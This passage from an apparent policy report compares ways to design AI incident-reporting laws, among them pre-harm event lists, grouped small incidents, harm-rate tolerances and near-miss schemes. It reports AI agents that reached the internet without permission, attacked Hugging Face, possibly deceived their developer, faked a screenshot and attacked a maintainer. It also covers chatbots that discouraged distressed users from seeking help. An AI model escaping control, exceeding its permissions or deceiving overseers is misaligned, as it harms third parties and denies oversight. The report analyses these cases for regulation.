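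Only the espionage and the exposed database clearly involved the kind of compromise that security-based regimes cover, so the criteria cover far more than those regimes do. Two of the results are debatable. The espionage went straight to escalation, although a group misusing a coding tool does not obviously match any item in the third criterion. The coding agent's attack on the maintainer looks more like a loss of control, but it led only to an alert. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or its model, so it is hard to say whose control it had escaped.

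The team walked through each incident, asking at which step the criteria would have led to escalation and on what evidence. They then changed some of the facts, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change. Walking through even one example can show that a rule gives no result or requires information nobody has.

The test on ten incidents cannot show how often the criteria would be right. The same people wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and decided which results were correct, and they acknowledge that other assessors might judge differently. They chose the incidents to cover different kinds of risk, so the share that qualified for escalation is a poor estimate of the share that would qualify in practice. All ten were already public, so the test leaves out undisclosed failures, which a reporting law most needs to find.

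### Why current laws miss incidents

The team used the ten cases to explain why laws such as the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 do not cover some failures, and identified four patterns.

The laws usually require a report only after harm is confirmed. A developer might see its model helping a user make a weapon and never learn what the user did next, because the harm would happen outside the developer's systems. Each incident must also qualify for reporting on its own. The EU's Code of Practice allows grouped reports, but this only saves paperwork and does not make small incidents reportable.

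Some thresholds are impossible to check in practice. To know whether its model had infringed fundamental rights, a developer would need to list the relevant EU laws, decide what counts as a violation of each, and look for signs of violations in its own data. California's threshold for catastrophic harm is easy to check but misses moderately serious events, such as Gomez and colleagues' example of a breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users. DORA uses several lower thresholds, including 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours' duration and losses of €100,000.

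Finally, the laws look for separate events, so they cannot handle a standing condition such as growing dependence on chatbots.

According to the paper, these patterns share a cause. A trigger depends on agreed definitions, and definitions are useful only if someone has the data to apply them. A legislature could set a sensible limit for emotional dependence and still receive no reports because nobody had agreed how to measure it. The paper therefore recommends settling definitions and data collection before writing triggers.

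There is also a case for requiring disclosure before definitions are settled. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, describes a dilemma in which acting early can entrench bad policy and waiting can leave people exposed to serious risks. On that view, an imperfect duty to disclose can produce the evidence needed to improve the definitions. AI companies have had years to agree on definitions voluntarily, but OpenAI and Anthropic still measure different things.

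### A list of events to report before harm

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, require governments to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of even a single case of certain diseases, including smallpox, SARS and new types of human influenza. If governments waited for enough deaths to prove that an outbreak was serious, it would be too late to contain it.

The third criterion in the ten-incident test applies the same idea to AI. Gomez and colleagues would reserve it for events where there is little time to intervene, severe and permanent harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and the harm that follows.

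Under such a list, a developer would report the theft of its model's weights without waiting for someone to be injured. OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion once it realized on 20 July that its agents were responsible, and nobody would have needed to decide whether the agents had deceived the company. OpenAI's proposed amendment to SB 53 also covers events before harm occurs, but only those that threaten another organization's confidential information.

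There is no test for loss of control comparable to a laboratory test for smallpox. Arnold and Llerena would accept either loss of control or deception as sufficient grounds for reporting, but they consider both too hard to prove for reporting to depend on them alone. One solution is to list events that an engineer can confirm from a log, such as an agent using a password nobody gave it or reaching the internet from an environment that was supposed to be closed. Such a list would soon be out of date, which is a good reason to let a regulator amend it without new legislation.

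The list would do little about chatbots that harm their users. It would also leave out dangerous capabilities discovered in testing, because the weapons criterion covers help that a developer observes in actual use. Separate proposals, such as Representative Moran's bill, deal with test findings.

### Grouping small incidents

DORA requires financial firms to add up small incidents with the same cause. If a fault takes a bank's payment app offline for an hour on several mornings, none of the outages may be serious enough to report. But if at least two outages occur within six months and together meet the thresholds, the bank must report them as one major incident. The fourth criterion in the ten-incident test similarly covers incidents with a shared cause, which can be a technical fault, an ability of the model, or the circumstances in which people use the model.

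Suppose the Lisbon bank's assistant tells 40,000 customers that no hardship scheme exists. If one in ten relies on the answer and pays €30 in late fees, the losses total €120,000. A law that applied DORA's €100,000 threshold to customers' losses would require the bank to report this. DORA itself would not, because a firm can only group events that already count as incidents, and wrong advice from a secure system does not. Grouping would therefore help only if the law also had a trigger based on harm or behavior.

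A company can group only the incidents it knows about. Schwab and colleagues found that every reporting duty in the twenty jurisdictions they studied requires an organization to report on what is within its own control, and that no authority is responsible for combining the reports. If three companies' chatbots gave the same dangerous advice, each company might see a handful of cases and report none. Even combining the companies' data would not always be enough. Intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaign, and according to Gomez and colleagues, data from the AI developers would not have revealed it.

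### Monitoring against a limit

For harms with no separate events to group, a law could require companies to measure how common the harm is and report when the rate crosses a set limit, or tolerance. The Bank of England already requires financial firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable.

For example, a companion app might have 2 million weekly users. In an ordinary week, the chatbot discourages 600 of them from seeking help when they are in distress, which is 30 per 100,000. A regulator sets the tolerance at 45 per 100,000 and requires a report if the rate stays above it for two weeks in a row. The company then updates its model.

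| Week | Users affected | Rate per 100,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 600 | 30 | Within the tolerance |
| First week after | 760 | 38 | Within the tolerance |
| Second week after | 1,040 | 52 | Over the tolerance |
| Third week after | 1,100 | 55 | Over for a second week, so the company must report |

This sets a date from which to count the reporting deadline for a continuing harm. No one has to prove that the chatbot harmed a particular user. A sycophantic update like the one OpenAI withdrew in 2025 might also show up in the figures before users complained.

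The choice of baseline affects when a gradual increase triggers a report. If the rate rises by 2 percent a month, it passes the original limit of 45 in the 21st month. But if the company recalculates its baseline every year and sets the limit 50 percent above it, the rate can grow by more than half in two years without triggering a report. A rule based only on changes also treats the original 600 people a week as normal. An absolute limit, closer to the Bank of England's approach, would avoid both problems, but someone would have to decide how much harm is acceptable.

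The tolerance would produce false alarms at small companies. An app with 20,000 users and the same underlying rate would have about six cases a week, but by chance alone it would have ten or more, and so exceed the tolerance, in roughly one week in twelve. Requiring two consecutive weeks above the tolerance would remove most of these false alarms, but it would also make a real increase harder to detect, and a small companion app may be among the riskier products.

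Gomez and colleagues propose agreeing on categories of harm, then replacing one-off studies with continuous monitoring, and then setting limits. They warn that developers will otherwise choose their own baselines. They also argue that severity should depend partly on who is affected, which could mean a lower limit for children. Some developers already estimate users' ages, so a separate count for children would be feasible.

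### Near misses without blame

Under International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) rules, countries investigate serious near misses as well as crashes, to prevent future accidents rather than to assign blame. In the US, pilots and air traffic controllers can also report their own mistakes to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator, the FAA, can punish them, but it generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days.

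*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because people do not volunteer information to an agency that may fine them for it. They suggest building separate systems if a government wants both.

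Sidhu and colleagues say AI has no widely used system for reporting near misses, and Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report them in any of the twenty jurisdictions they studied. South Korea's voluntary guidance for financial companies comes closest. It asks firms to report as soon as they are concerned that a serious AI incident may occur, whereas the EU's Code lets the provider first decide whether the near miss matters.

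OpenAI's agents had reached the internet without permission by 26 May 2026, more than six weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. A duty to report near misses could have alerted outsiders in time to act. But a regulator might have received this warning among many others that led to nothing, and its importance is easier to see in hindsight.

Aviation's promise of anonymity would be hard to keep in AI reporting. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, but only a few companies train frontier models, so a detailed report could identify the company even without its name. Protection would also need limits, so that a company that reported an escaped agent and then resumed the same test without fixing the cause could not use its report as a defense.

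### Reporting what changes the understanding of risk

Arnold and Llerena propose a broader test, based on whether the information is likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks. They suggest including events that are unexpected, indicate advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or demonstrate a safety or security failure.

This trigger would probably have covered the agents' message board, and it would also cover a dangerous ability that a developer discovers in testing. A regulator could exempt repeats of familiar failures, such as another agent faking a screenshot, because people would learn little from them.

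This test would require a company to predict what a regulator would find surprising, which is a vague basis for a fine. The SEC rule relies on a similar judgment, which shows that the approach can work, but that judgment also gives companies a say in what they disclose. The test is also better for learning about failures than for holding companies accountable. If a hundred users have died after similar conversations with a chatbot, another death may add little new information, but a regulator should still hear about it.

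The table applies the five proposals to cases from the report so far.

| Case | List of events before harm | Grouping | Tolerance | Near-miss scheme | Change in understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT | No | Yes, if OpenAI linked them to similar cases | Only if such conversations became more common | Doubtful; OpenAI's systems flagged messages before his death | Probably, for the weakening of safeguards in long conversations |
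| A bank chatbot's false advice to thousands of customers | No | Yes, if losses are large enough | Only if errors became more common | No | Probably not |
| The agents' message board, May 2026 | Yes, once the agents reached the internet | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Astra's hacking ability | No | No | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| Slow dependence on a companion app | No | Doubtful; there are no separate incidents | Yes, if the rate crossed the limit | No | Yes, if a company measured something new |

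A law would need at least two of these triggers to cover both agents and chatbots. A list of events and a tolerance would be a reasonable pair, because an engineer can check the list against logs and a regulator can check the tolerance against figures. Neither would reliably cover the bank's wrong advice, and grouping fits that case best.

### Adapting an existing channel

A government can attach a new trigger to a reporting channel it already runs. Israeli banks, for example, already report suspected money laundering to the country's anti-money-laundering authority. According to *New Israeli Regulatory Requirement*, a summary by the law firm Barnea Jaffa Lande, the authority now asks them to report such suspicions when they involve generative AI or deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). This covers both fake identity documents shown to the bank and deepfakes that trick customers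 into sending money elsewhere. The authority lists warning signs, such as lips that do not match the speech on a video call.

One of its examples is a Hong Kong gang that used deepfakes to replace its members' photos with photos from stolen identity documents. The gang got past selfie checks and opened accounts at 30 banks. The authority made the change to prepare banks, though it had found no widespread abuse in Israel. The law firm calls the change a requirement, while Schwab and colleagues class the document as soft law. They think banks tend to follow guidance from their supervisor, so the difference may be small in practice.

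In the United States, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN, 2024) asked banks to include the key term "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" when they report suspicious activity involving deepfakes. The term does not make more events reportable, but it lets an analyst find the relevant reports with one search. Cybersecurity and privacy regulators could request a similar term for incidents caused by AI agents, since many of their forms do not ask about AI.

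The main gain from India's changes is that CERT-In may learn when a break-in involved AI, since AI-assisted break-ins were already reportable as break-ins. Schwab and colleagues describe CERT-In as adding AI-assisted attacks to the events that trigger its six-hour reporting duty. CERT-In's *Guidelines regarding AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Protection and Response Requirements for Original Equipment Manufacturers* (2026) are less definite. They say that technology suppliers "should" notify CERT-In and affected organizations immediately if attackers use AI to exploit their products, and they restate the six-hour rule separately for cyber incidents in general.

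CERT-In's *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026) tells organizations to assess their AI systems for bias and unsafe outputs, but its reporting advice covers only cyber incidents.

India's 2022 list of reportable incidents would be fairly easy to extend. *Types of cyber security incidents mandatorily to be reported by service providers* (Dalmia) reproduces the twentieth item, which covers attacks and "malicious/ suspicious activities affecting" systems related to AI. If the item also covered unauthorized activities by AI systems, it would include many losses of control. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the Indian duty does not depend on severity or actual impact. The extended trigger would therefore be one of the widest anywhere, and companies would have only six hours to report even trivial cases.

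Both countries' changes concern people who use AI to commit crimes, so neither would cover a bank's own AI adviser that steers pensioners into unsuitable investments.

### Building a separate AI channel

The EU has built separate reporting channels for AI, which allowed it to write a trigger based on harm. Japan's procurement rules and a Brazilian rule for the courts also create separate channels. Such channels can take years to have much effect. The EU's reporting duty for high-risk systems will have almost nothing to apply to until December 2027, more than three years after the AI Act became law. A regulator that already supervises an industry can issue guidance in months, but only to the companies it supervises.

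Schwab and colleagues point out that mature financial regimes require firms to look for common causes and set tolerances, and that none of the AI provisions they examined requires either. A financial supervisor could probably extend these methods to chatbot advice sooner than a new AI agency could develop them.

Wei and Heim divide the design of a reporting system into seven choices:

- whether the goal is learning or accountability
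- who submits reports and who receives them
- whether the system covers safety, rights or security incidents
- whether it covers hazards and near misses or only actual harm
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
- whether reporters are named, confidential or anonymous
- what the recipient does with a report, such as sharing it, starting an audit or taking action against the company

A government that uses an existing reporting channel also takes on its rules for most of these questions. A new channel lets the government set its own rules, but rules that work for one kind of failure may not suit another. For example, confidential reporting may encourage a developer to admit to a near miss, but the family of a teenager who died may want a public investigation.

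The framework therefore supports using several reporting channels. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programs for different groups of aviation workers. Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91 percent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one system, but air traffic staff supplied 7 percent and added details to another 7 percent. Hospitals, users and companies that build products on an AI model could each notice things the model's developer cannot.

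The comparison with bird strikes is limited because a strike usually leaves physical evidence, while manipulation by a chatbot may not. A system with several reporting channels would also need a common format and an authority that reads all the reports together.

### Costs and replies

Figures from OpenAI suggest that reports about agents would not overwhelm regulators. The company allegedly told California about more than 80 losses of control and has notified more than 100 organizations about its agents. One of the largest developers might therefore file dozens of reports, or perhaps a few hundred, over many months. Chatbots could produce far more, since more than a million people a week may show signs of distress in conversations with ChatGPT. Individual reports would be useless at that scale, which is the best argument for tolerances. Arnold and Llerena would have the basic duty cover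 many events but ask little of companies, and would require detailed disclosures only for a narrower group of events. A company still dealing with an incident could start with a simple notice.

Tolerances give companies the strongest reason not to look, since a company that never measures dependence will not find that it has exceeded a limit on it. A law that sets tolerances would have to require companies to measure, as proposals for minimum testing would for dangerous capabilities. Reports from outsiders would also help. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Those incidents were service faults, which customers notice quickly, so outsiders would probably find a smaller share of manipulation cases.

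Measuring harm in conversations also means analyzing them, and people tell chatbots things they would not tell their families. Sidhu and colleagues warn that removing names may not be enough, because researchers have shown that anonymized data can sometimes be traced back to individuals. A company could reduce the risk by sending the regulator only weekly counts and deleting the underlying text quickly, but then a parent or investigator could not later find out what a chatbot had told a child. Keeping only flagged conversations, for a limited time, seems a fair compromise, although those are also the most sensitive.

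A leaked report could expose a company's secrets or help an attacker, and any report could become evidence in a lawsuit. The second problem is worst for near-miss schemes, because companies would be describing mistakes that nobody else knew about. According to Schwab and colleagues, an Indian committee on AI in finance recommended a "tolerant, good-faith approach" to encourage early disclosure. A law could go further by keeping the report itself out of court while leaving the facts and the company's internal records open to investigation. Victims would lose little, since the report would not have existed without this protection.

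Reports also need qualified readers. Schwab and colleagues counted 144 bodies with a role in AI governance, of which only nine were dedicated AI regulators. Arnold and Llerena suggest using outside auditors and passing reports to national governments, which have more expertise than a state emergency office. They also want the United States and its allies to share information about AI incidents. Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with non-EU countries, but only those that have signed a confidentiality agreement.
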